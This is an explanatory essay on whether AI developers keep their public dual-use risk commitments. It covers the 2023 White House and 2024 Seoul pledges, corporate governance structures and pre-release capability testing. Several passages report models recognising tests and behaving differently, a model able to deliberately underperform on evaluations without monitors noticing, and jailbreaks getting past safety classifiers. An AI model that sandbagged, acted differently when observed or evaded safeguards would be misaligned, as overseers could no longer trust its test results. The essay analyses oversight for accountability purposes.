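# Do AI developers keep their dual-use risk commitments when they release models?

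## What dual-use commitments are and how follow-through can be judged

Dual-use risk is the risk that people will use a technology built for beneficial purposes to cause serious harm. AI developers have acknowledged this risk in their own products for years, several of them since their founding, and have made public promises about how they will test their models and who may use them. A commitment is a company's public statement that it will or will not do something, whether or not a law requires it. Follow-through means doing what the company committed to, at the time and to the standard it stated. Most of these companies build general-purpose models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Others build models only for biology. Firms that make DNA to order have faced a similar problem for longer.

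A model that can work out why a laboratory procedure failed is useful to a team developing a vaccine, and would be just as useful to someone trying to grow a dangerous virus. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. It is much less certain how far such help raises the danger in practice, since an attacker would still have to obtain materials and carry out difficult work by hand.

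The two uses are even harder to separate in computer security, where finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both repairing it and breaking in. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), seven companies agreed to test for cyber skills while "bearing in mind" that these might have defensive uses and might belong in a product. A developer that left every dangerous skill out of its models would remove the beneficial use too. Most commitments therefore concern how a company tests a model, who gets access to it and under what protections.

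### What the usual safeguards can and cannot do

In a staged release, a developer makes a model available in steps, by size, feature or group of users, and checks the results before taking the next step. The aim is to find problems while they are small and the developer can still act on them. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have more options for dealing with misuse if they release in stages, or if they keep the model on their own servers and let customers send requests to it. But the first few hundred vetted users are unlikely to try what a determined criminal would, so a first stage without incidents is weak evidence that the last will be safe. The stages also don't work as a safety check if the next one comes on a fixed date regardless of what early users found. And a developer can't return to an earlier stage once it publishes open weights, the trained parameters with which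 anyone can run and modify the model. Holden Karnofsky pointed out in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment that anyone with access to the weights could undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model produce harm. Unlike a fixed set of questions, it lets testers adapt to the model and follow up on apparent weaknesses. Even when a red team finds flaws, it cannot show that none are left. Bengio and colleagues report that results vary with who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model may use, and that some researchers doubt whether red-teaming gives reproducible results. Models have also become more likely to recognise a test and behave differently in it. Karnofsky raised the related problem that a model that seems to lack a dangerous ability may display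 it when prompted differently or trained further. Even a thorough red-team report cannot determine whether a model should be released unless someone has decided beforehand which findings would stop the release.

External review is assessment of a model or a company's practices by people the company does not employ. It is useful because a developer with a launch date and investors is poorly placed to judge its own product. But the developer controls what outside reviewers see and for how long, and they usually have no say in what it does with their findings. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* quotes researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies AI and society, who called evaluation "meaningless" unless regulators can block a dangerous model. They were comparing AI with the pharmaceutical industry, where a regulator decides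 whether a product can go on sale. "Meaningless" seems too strong, because even though the developer makes the decision to release, a critical public review can embarrass it into changing course.

### From a general statement to something outsiders can check

A company can agree that its technology is dangerous without promising anything. "We take misuse seriously" is so general that only open recklessness would contradict it. The next step is a specific promise that names an act, the models it covers and a time. The third step is an act that leaves evidence outsiders can find, such as a dated report or a statement from the people who did the testing. The last step is a consequence if the company doesn't do what it promised, which could be a fine, a postponed launch or at least a public explanation.

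Karnofsky's primer works through an example that covers most of this chain. The worry is that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The tripwire is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. If a model reaches the tripwire, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must guard the weights so well that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do this should neither deploy the model nor even store it. Nobody can test the tripwire directly, since that would mean letting volunteers build weapons. Developers instead use easier tests, such as questions in biology and chemistry, and can leave a margin by acting when a model comes near the tripwire. Karnofsky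 calls this arrangement an if-then commitment, and many developers have since built their safety frameworks on it. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. An if-then commitment requires the developer to wait until it has the safeguards in place, but when the commitment is voluntary, the developer itself decides whether it has to wait.

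Enforcement is often missing. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, four major developers agreed at the November 2023 Bletchley Park summit to open their systems to testing before deployment, and Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments. The ministry replied that the agreements just reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

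Whether a company has kept a commitment can depend on how the commitment is worded. Suppose a company promises that "outside experts will test every major model before release". This is much better than "we take misuse seriously", but its terms are still open to interpretation. "Outside experts" could mean a government institute, or two consultants paid by the company and bound by a confidentiality agreement. "Test" could mean six weeks with the finished model and its safeguards switched off, or an afternoon using a chat interface. The company decides which models are "major", so it could exempt a new one by calling it a preview or an update. "Before release" doesn't specify whether a trial with 10,000 customers counts as release, or whether the experts must test the version that customers eventually get.

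If the company releases a model and publishes nothing about outside testing, an observer cannot tell whether it has broken its commitment. The experts may have tested the model thoroughly under confidentiality, or the company may have decided that this model was not major. The observer would learn very little more if the company said that "external partners" took part.

A stricter version might read: "Before we sell access to any new model or publish its weights, two organisations that we name will have four weeks with the final version, and we will publish their reports on launch day. If a report is missing, we will postpone the launch." Anyone with the launch date and the company's website can check most of this in a few minutes, but the testers would need to confirm that they had the final version for four weeks. A strict promise is much easier to break, which is presumably one reason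 companies seldom make them. A checkable promise can still be a poor one, because a company could name two weak testers and meet every term.

### A five-way scale

Once a promise has a text and a date, the company's follow-through gets one of five ratings. The examples in the table use the same invented promise as before.

| Rating | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The company did what it promised, at the time and to the standard it stated | Named testers examine the final version, and their reports appear on launch day |
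| Kept in weaker form | The company acted, but late, for fewer models or to a lower standard | The reports appear six weeks after launch, or cover an earlier version |
| Revised before it applied | The company changed or withdrew the promise before a case arose that it covered | The company drops outside testing in March and launches its next model in May |
| Not kept | A case arose while the promise was in force, and the company did not act | The company launches the model without any outside test |
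| Cannot be verified | Public evidence does not settle what the company did | The company mentions outside testers but gives no names, dates or findings |

The middle rating needs the most care. A company that openly changes a policy has not broken it, and there can be good reasons for a change, such as discovering that a test measured nothing useful. But customers, employees and governments may have relied on the old wording. If a company privately learns that its next model will cross a threshold and raises the threshold a week before launch, it has technically revised the promise before it applied, but few people would equate that with a revision made two years ahead. Assessors therefore have to consider the date of the change alongside whatever outsiders can learn about when the company knew.

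If a commitment is rated "cannot be verified", the company may still have kept it. But the company has little claim to the benefit of the doubt if it chose the vague wording or withheld the records needed to check. A rating of "kept" also means little without the text of the promise, because a company that promises almost nothing will easily keep its promises.

### The White House commitments of July and September 2023

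On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Two of them directly concern testing and release. In the first commitment, the companies promised to red-team their models internally and externally for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns, including biological and cyber risks, and to draw on independent experts "for all major public releases of new models within scope". In the sixth, they promised to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope, covering safety evaluations, limitations and the results of adversarial testing. They could leave out dangerous-capability results that would be irresponsible to disclose.

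The red-teaming clause resembles the invented promise but lacks the word "before". That word does appear in the administration's public fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), where the companies commit to security testing of their systems "before their release". In the formal text, the preamble mentions a duty to make products safe before introducing them to the public, and the reporting clause refers to tests of a model's "fitness for deployment". A company that tested only after launch would therefore have a poor argument that it had complied, but the red-teaming clause itself contains no deadline.

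The scope clause leaves a larger gap. The commitments on particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the examples of that frontier. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, observed in a CNAS (2023) commentary that a new model only as capable as GPT-4 would therefore carry no obligation. It is also unclear whether "current" refers to July 2023 or to the date of each later release. The first reading covers practically every flagship model of the following years, while the second covers only models that are more powerful than all their rivals when released.

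*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, lists other things the companies had not specified: how red-team results would affect release decisions, whether outside experts would see the version about to be deployed, and how they would decide whether to release open weights. Meta and most of the other companies already disagreed about open weights. On weights, the fact sheet contains only the agreement that companies should release them "only when intended", which rules out leaks and theft but lets each company decide whether to publish its own.

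Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as "an important bridge to government action". The second group signed a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. Its scope is set by each company's own most advanced model, so it covers firms that were far from the industry frontier. These companies must give attention to biological, cyber and other listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". That is sensible for a maker of image software, but it leaves each company to judge which risks are relevant. Both groups intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues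 came into force. Neither text contains a penalty or names anyone to check compliance.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, go further on release. Sixteen organisations initially agreed to them. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined by 7 February 2025. In December 2024, 17 companies in China adopted a separate set of AI Safety Commitments. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found its language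 close to that of the Seoul text, including the promises of red-teaming and transparency.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in full by AGORA, covers "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The signatories agreed to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". They would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and would continue development and deployment only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds. The strongest promise in any of these joint texts is their commitment, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

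Signatories of the Seoul agreement committed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and anyone can check whether they did. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, out of twenty signatories. METR's separate list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as signatories that had published none. Some companies also gave their own accounts. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), written for the Paris summit, cited the Preparedness Framework the company had published in December 2023. Publishing a framework doesn't show that a company follows it, and Bengio and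 colleagues found few external assessments and no standardised audits of whether companies do.

The promise not to deploy is much harder to rate. Each company sets its own thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and judges whether its safeguards are enough. A company that has never announced a breach may have kept its risks low, or it may have set the threshold too high for any of its models to reach. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, and that they would explain how, "if at all", outsiders help check their adherence. They may withhold information from the public if disclosing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the change and their reasons.

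## Founding statements and the company structures meant to uphold them

Under the Seoul text, each company judges its own models, so it matters who inside the company makes that judgement and who can replace them. OpenAI and Anthropic both designed legal structures to stop investors from overriding the company's purpose. DeepMind's founders sought something similar when they sold to Google, and xAI had a weaker version for about a year. The founders of all four companies spoke about the dangers of AI, but they made few promises specific enough for anyone to tell whether they were broken.

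### What the founders promised

When OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research company, it warned that human-level AI could do great damage to society "if built or used incorrectly". The warning acknowledged dual-use risk but did not promise any action. OpenAI was more concrete about openness, saying it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code and would share any patents with the world. Published code also reaches people who want to do harm, so this openness was bound to conflict with caution about misuse.

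The original wording of OpenAI's announcement is uncertain. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, posted a copy the same day (Conn, 2015, *OpenAI Announced*). In that copy, OpenAI wanted AI to be as broadly distributed "as is possible safely". The word "safely" was the only limit on distribution in the text. OpenAI's own page now reads "as possible", and neither page explains the difference.

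OpenAI changed its position on publishing in its 2018 Charter, writing that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, and that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. On the five-way scale, this counts as a promise revised before it applied, because OpenAI announced the change about ten months before it first held back a model, GPT-2.

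The Charter also contains the most specific founding promise that any of the four companies made. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Outsiders could easily see whether OpenAI had stopped competing, but not whether it was obliged to, because OpenAI itself judges a rival's values and prospects.

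It is now unclear whether the promise still stands. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five principles for OpenAI that did not include the promise, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. But Altman did not describe his text as a replacement for the Charter, which is still on OpenAI's website. He expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is much looser than the promise and names no specific condition that would trigger it. He also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, yet gave no reason for leaving this one out. The fairest rating is "cannot be verified", because OpenAI has not clearly withdrawn the promise or explained whether any rival has met its conditions.

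Anthropic's first public announcement, in May 2021, described the large models of the time as useful but unpredictable, unreliable and opaque. It contained no rule about misuse or release. The company made a firmer promise in the documents for its first major funding round in 2021. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, those documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would begin electing directors in 2023.

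DeepMind's founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of their sale to Google in January 2014. According to later press accounts, the terms also banned military use of the technology. Google never published the terms or named the board's members, so nobody outside could check them. xAI, which Elon Musk launched in July 2023, announced that its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. Musk argued that an AI built to be curious and seek the truth would be safe because it would find humanity interesting. His argument is about how models will behave and doesn't address what people might do with them. Some smaller firms were more concrete at launch. For example, EvolutionaryScale, which makes biological design models, published a framework for responsible development.

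### OpenAI's nonprofit and the business beneath it

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors must serve its stated purpose, and if they don't, the state attorney general can take them to court on the public's behalf. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that its primary fiduciary duty, the duty to put someone else's interests first, is "to humanity". Humanity cannot sue to enforce that duty, so in practice enforcement depends on the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters.

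OpenAI found that donations would not pay for the computing power it wanted, so in 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The cap was meant to weaken the incentive to pursue unlimited profit, though a cap that high would take effect only if OpenAI became enormously valuable. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed both the cap and the Charter's stop-competing clause as ways its structure aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

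The nonprofit's board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023, when it removed Sam Altman as chief executive and said he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors had no vote, but within days more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of them also stood to lose money, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employee shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Within five days, OpenAI agreed to bring Altman back. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

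This episode is only indirect evidence that staff and investors will defeat any such structure, though people often cite it as proof. WilmerHale, a law firm hired to review the events, concluded that the removal came from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, the new chair, responded by citing WilmerHale's conclusion. Even on Toner's account, the board was not trying to stop a particular model. Still, staff could make the same threat to leave if a board blocked a lucrative release, and directors could not make them stay.

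In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a reorganisation that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It gave up that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the two attorneys general. The reorganisation it completed on 28 October 2025 removed the cap on returns and made the business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them.

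The attorneys general set conditions for not opposing the reorganisation. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A safety committee of the Foundation can require the business to take precautions, up to halting a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the board of the business. These conditions are much more precise than the Charter, and state officials can act if OpenAI breaks them, but they would first have to learn of the breach. When the reorganisation took effect, almost the same people sat on both boards, so most Foundation directors had to supervise decisions they had helped make at the business.

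Private parties have had less success enforcing OpenAI's purpose. Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to undo the conversion and remove Altman. A federal jury found in May 2026 that he had filed too late, and the judge dismissed the case (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork For IPO*, 2026). The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Musk's lawyer plans to appeal (Eadicicco and Duffy, *OpenAI files for IPO*, 2026).

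OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 8 June 2026. It had not decided on the timing and thought some of its plans would be easier as a private company. A listing would not by itself let new shareholders choose the directors, since that right belongs to the Foundation, but it would give the company a public share price that could fall when a product is late. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* also reported talks about the US government buying a stake, which would give the government a financial interest in a company it may need to regulate.

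### Anthropic's public benefit corporation and Trust

Anthropic has been a Delaware public benefit corporation from the start, which legally allows its directors to delay a model for the public's sake even when shareholders lose money, but does not require them to. As Anthropic pointed out, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so the people whom a dangerous model might harm have no direct power over the board. Under Delaware law, stockholders can sue over how directors balance their duties only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Once Anthropic went public, a campaign group could in theory buy enough stock to sue. It would be unlikely to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in it.

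Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to fill this gap. It has places for five trustees who have no financial stake in the company, and its power works through a chain:

1. The trustees hold a special class of stock, Class T, which lets them elect and remove some of the directors.
2. Their share of the board grows with time and with the company's fundraising, from one director out of five at first to a majority.
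3. The directors choose and oversee the chief executive, who runs the company.

The trustees cannot themselves dismiss the chief executive or stop a release. They receive advance notice of certain major decisions and can request information. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), outside lawyers who helped design the arrangement, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company may refuse these requests in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of stockholders can go to court to enforce the Trust's terms, but the public cannot.

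Under the original plan, most changes to the Trust needed the trustees' consent, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders could alter it without that consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" for an experimental design, and the required majority was to rise as the Trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not published the details or demonstrated that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The complaint was reasonable, because requiring 60% of the stock, held by three investors, would protect the Trust much less than requiring 90%, held by hundreds. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an outside reading of the company's legal charter, found that one clause seemed to make the Class T stock permanent unless the Trust itself chose otherwise, though the writer admitted that this reading "seems crazy".

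In 2023, Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority of its board within four years. It kept that promise in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board and Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now formed a majority. It is harder to judge whether the earlier steps happened on time, because the company's 2023 post did not give the fundraising milestones that could have made them due sooner.

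Much more of the structure became public when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must submit before it sells shares to the public, on 26 October. The shares began trading on 19 November. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) set out who can vote on what:

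| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and most existing shareholders | One vote per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain special matters only |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters, unless the law requires it |
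| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |

Public investors therefore cannot outvote either the founders or the Trust. Founder control is common in technology companies, and Lichtenberg (2026) traces parts of the design to other firms in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic told investors that the arrangement as a whole had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

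The new structure changes who might override the Trust. In 2023 the obvious worry was outside investors. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Whether this is reassuring depends on how both groups would act when safety costs money. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million shares for each founder, including some stock options, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. But the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, and the votes of Class E depend almost entirely on how much stock employees have pledged to charity. People who plan to give their shares away may still want those shares to be worth more.

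The trustees have changed as well. The first five included Paul Christiano, a researcher on how to make AI systems do what people intend, who left in 2024. Later appointments include Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees don't test models, so they may not need AI safety expertise themselves, but they have to choose directors who can tell when a test result is worrying. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) names two members of the board's new safety and risk committee: Narasimhan, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither comes from AI research, though Narasimhan has long experience of getting risky products approved by a regulator.

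The same report describes a weak point in how Anthropic chooses directors. Because the Trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee, so she helps pick candidates for the board that supervises her. The Trust still decides who fills its own four seats.

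### DeepMind and xAI

DeepMind had no independent owner to uphold its arrangements. Its leaders spent years negotiating for separate legal status within Google, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. Google publicly pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but removed the pledge from its AI principles in February 2025. DeepMind's internal councils review safety and responsibility, but Google can change their membership or powers at any time.

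xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. CNBC reported in 2025 that the company had ended that status by May 2024, without a public announcement. Musk was fighting OpenAI in court over its own move towards profit at about the same time. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, took over xAI in early 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. Nobody outside the company had a right to object when it dropped its public purpose, which is a serious limit on what the legal form can do when one person holds control.

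### Whether the structures can withstand commercial pressure

OpenAI's retreat from its planned reorganisation in May 2025 is the best evidence that structure matters. The attorneys general could bargain over safety because a charity owned the controlling interest. In an ordinary company, the directors and shareholders could have reorganised without asking the attorneys general. At Anthropic, directors who delay a dangerous model have legal protection, and public shareholders cannot vote most of them out. The company also warned investors in its prospectus that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose, so they would have little basis for claiming surprise if it did.

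But Anthropic's directors face commercial pressure no matter who elects them. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover the first year. The rest depends on revenue, which was $16.96 billion in the third quarter. Many of its computing contracts require payment whether or not it uses the capacity. The directors could probably postpone a model by a few months, but a two-year delay might put the company at risk.

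Anthropic argues that safety and commercial success usually support each other, because research on the most capable models needs money and a company that falls behind has little influence on the rest of the industry. It expects the Trust to deal with extreme events and long-range issues and to stay out of ordinary business decisions. Altman similarly defends OpenAI's huge spending on computing as a way to make AI cheap and widely available. Both arguments are plausible for most decisions, but they don't help with a release that would be both very profitable and very dangerous, which is the case these structures were built for. Anthropic has not yet shown publicly that the Trust would prevail in such a case.

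## Red-teaming and dangerous-capability tests before release

To know whether a release is dangerous, a board relies mostly on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something seriously harmful or help a person do it. For weapons, testers usually try to measure uplift, which is how much better a person performs a harmful task with the model than without it. Red teams then try to break the safeguards. Outside bodies run some of these tests, but the developer runs most and decides what the results mean.

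OpenAI described the process in unusual detail when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The product browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. The table traces the launch using OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and its Preparedness Framework.

| Step | Who decided | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | OpenAI staff, after consulting biosecurity experts | The two main routes to harm, without the detailed scenarios |
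| Choice of tests | OpenAI staff, who took some tests from outside firms | What each test measured and most of the scores |
| Bringing out the model's full ability | OpenAI's testers | The kinds of method, but not the amount of effort |
| Comparison with the threshold | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | The wording of the threshold and a short explanation |
| Choice of safeguards | The same people | A summary of a longer internal report |
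| Decision to release | OpenAI's leaders | The launch |
| System card | OpenAI | Whatever the company chose to publish |

### From a threat model to a decision

A threat model describes who might misuse a model, what they would try to do and where the model would help them. OpenAI considered novices who want to make or obtain known biological threats, and experts who want to make or modify them. Only help to novices counted towards its "High" threshold. OpenAI expected an attacker to need the model repeatedly over weeks or months. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) makes a similar assumption, though Anthropic admitted it could not be confident that a short exchange would be useless to a novice.

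Much of the later work depends on the assumption that attackers need sustained help. If they do, a developer can concentrate on blocking "universal jailbreaks", which bypass the safeguards on almost any question, and can ban suspicious users before they get enough help. If one good answer is enough, these measures offer much less protection.

The choice of tests also matters, because OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent gave mixed results. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, every model in the comparison beat the average human score of 40%, including the much older GPT-4o. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, every model scored below 42%, the median for a group of 19 scientists with PhDs. Seven biosecurity experts, who each spent three to five hours with the model, thought it could reduce days of research to minutes, but they also found errors that could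 set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI published all these results, but a developer that reported only the protocol questions could have made the same model look much safer.

Testers also have to bring out everything the model can do. OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse, and tried various prompts and software tools, but still called its results a lower bound. Outside tests of ChatGPT agent show how a score can understate a model's ability. While SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, was running the tests, the product apparently began answering after a single short step of reasoning. Its scores on the questions it answered this way fell below those of o3, an earlier model.

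Newer models might also hide their abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the company's model GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without its monitors noticing. That finding comes largely from experiments in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors. A low score could therefore mislead testers, but there is no evidence that Astra's scores did.

OpenAI's threshold is whether the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. Staff have to infer the answer from easier tests, as with the tripwire in Karnofsky's primer, so the decision depends on judgement even when the scores are precise. Anthropic's policy in 2025 gave that judgement to its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer.

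Once OpenAI had decided to treat ChatGPT agent as "High", it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added automated monitors that could block its answers, and arranged to ban users who sought help with weapons. Sixteen red-teamers with relevant PhDs then attacked an early version. They submitted 179 sets of conversations, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI reports that before launch it either fixed each problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. This is good evidence that the red-teaming improved the product, though outsiders cannot check how many of the 16 problems OpenAI fixed.

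OpenAI also gave people without a biology background hour-long quizzes about producing two dangerous agents. On one quiz, participants averaged 44.7% using search engines and other ordinary resources and 50.5% with ChatGPT agent. On the other, they averaged 37.8% and 36.9%, respectively. OpenAI designed the trial to detect only a large effect, so the model may have given a smaller advantage that the trial missed. An hour of written questions is also a poor match for a threat model in which the attacker works with the model for weeks.

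Outsiders learn about all this from the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. They see the reasons the company gives for its decision, but not whether anyone inside objected. The company can edit the card after launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists several such changes from September 2026, including corrected scores on a health test it had set up wrongly. Six days after launch, OpenAI expanded its warning that a lack of observed failures does not prove a model is reliable. Logging the changes publicly is good practice, but customers who read the card on launch day had less accurate information.

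### Acting before the danger is certain

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The same safeguards were required if Anthropic had not established that a model was far enough below this threshold. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes trials of how much the model helped people with acquiring bioweapons, red-teaming by experts and several sets of biology questions. After these tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It stressed that it had not concluded that the model had done so, and said it might relax the safeguards if later tests showed that it had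 not.

This reasoning is sound, because a model may fail a test only because the testers prompted it badly. Bad prompting hardly mattered with weak models, which fell far short however they were prompted. But once a model matches specialists on the written questions, those questions can no longer show that it is harmless. Only long, expensive trials with real people could do that. Adding safeguards can be quicker and cheaper, even though the model will then refuse some legitimate biologists' questions. A precautionary rating therefore doesn't prove that a model would help a terrorist.

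The policy required Anthropic to make Opus 4 robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" it. Anthropic took this to mean putting significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledged that others might read it more strictly. Its main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate models that monitor a conversation and block dangerous answers. In a public challenge to an earlier set of classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four did so on all eight, which took them an estimated 50 hours on average.

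That is encouraging, but the classifiers protecting Opus 4 were smaller and Anthropic had tuned them to raise fewer false alarms, so they may have been easier to defeat. Anthropic kept its promise to apply ASL-3 as it interpreted the standard, but outsiders had only a redacted report to judge whether it met a stricter interpretation. Anthropic had also dropped an earlier promise to define the next level, ASL-4, by this stage.

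OpenAI followed the same reasoning two months later. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI classified as "High" for biological risk. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice, but its previous models had come close to the threshold, and it worried that several small improvements together might have crossed it. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating in August.

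OpenAI's system card supports a rating of "kept" for the safeguards against misuse, because the company put them in place before launch and published tests of them. OpenAI's framework also required strong protection for the model's weights, but there is much less evidence about this part of the commitment, so it is rated "cannot be verified". *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the launch, objected that OpenAI had not said whether it met its own security standard, and that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

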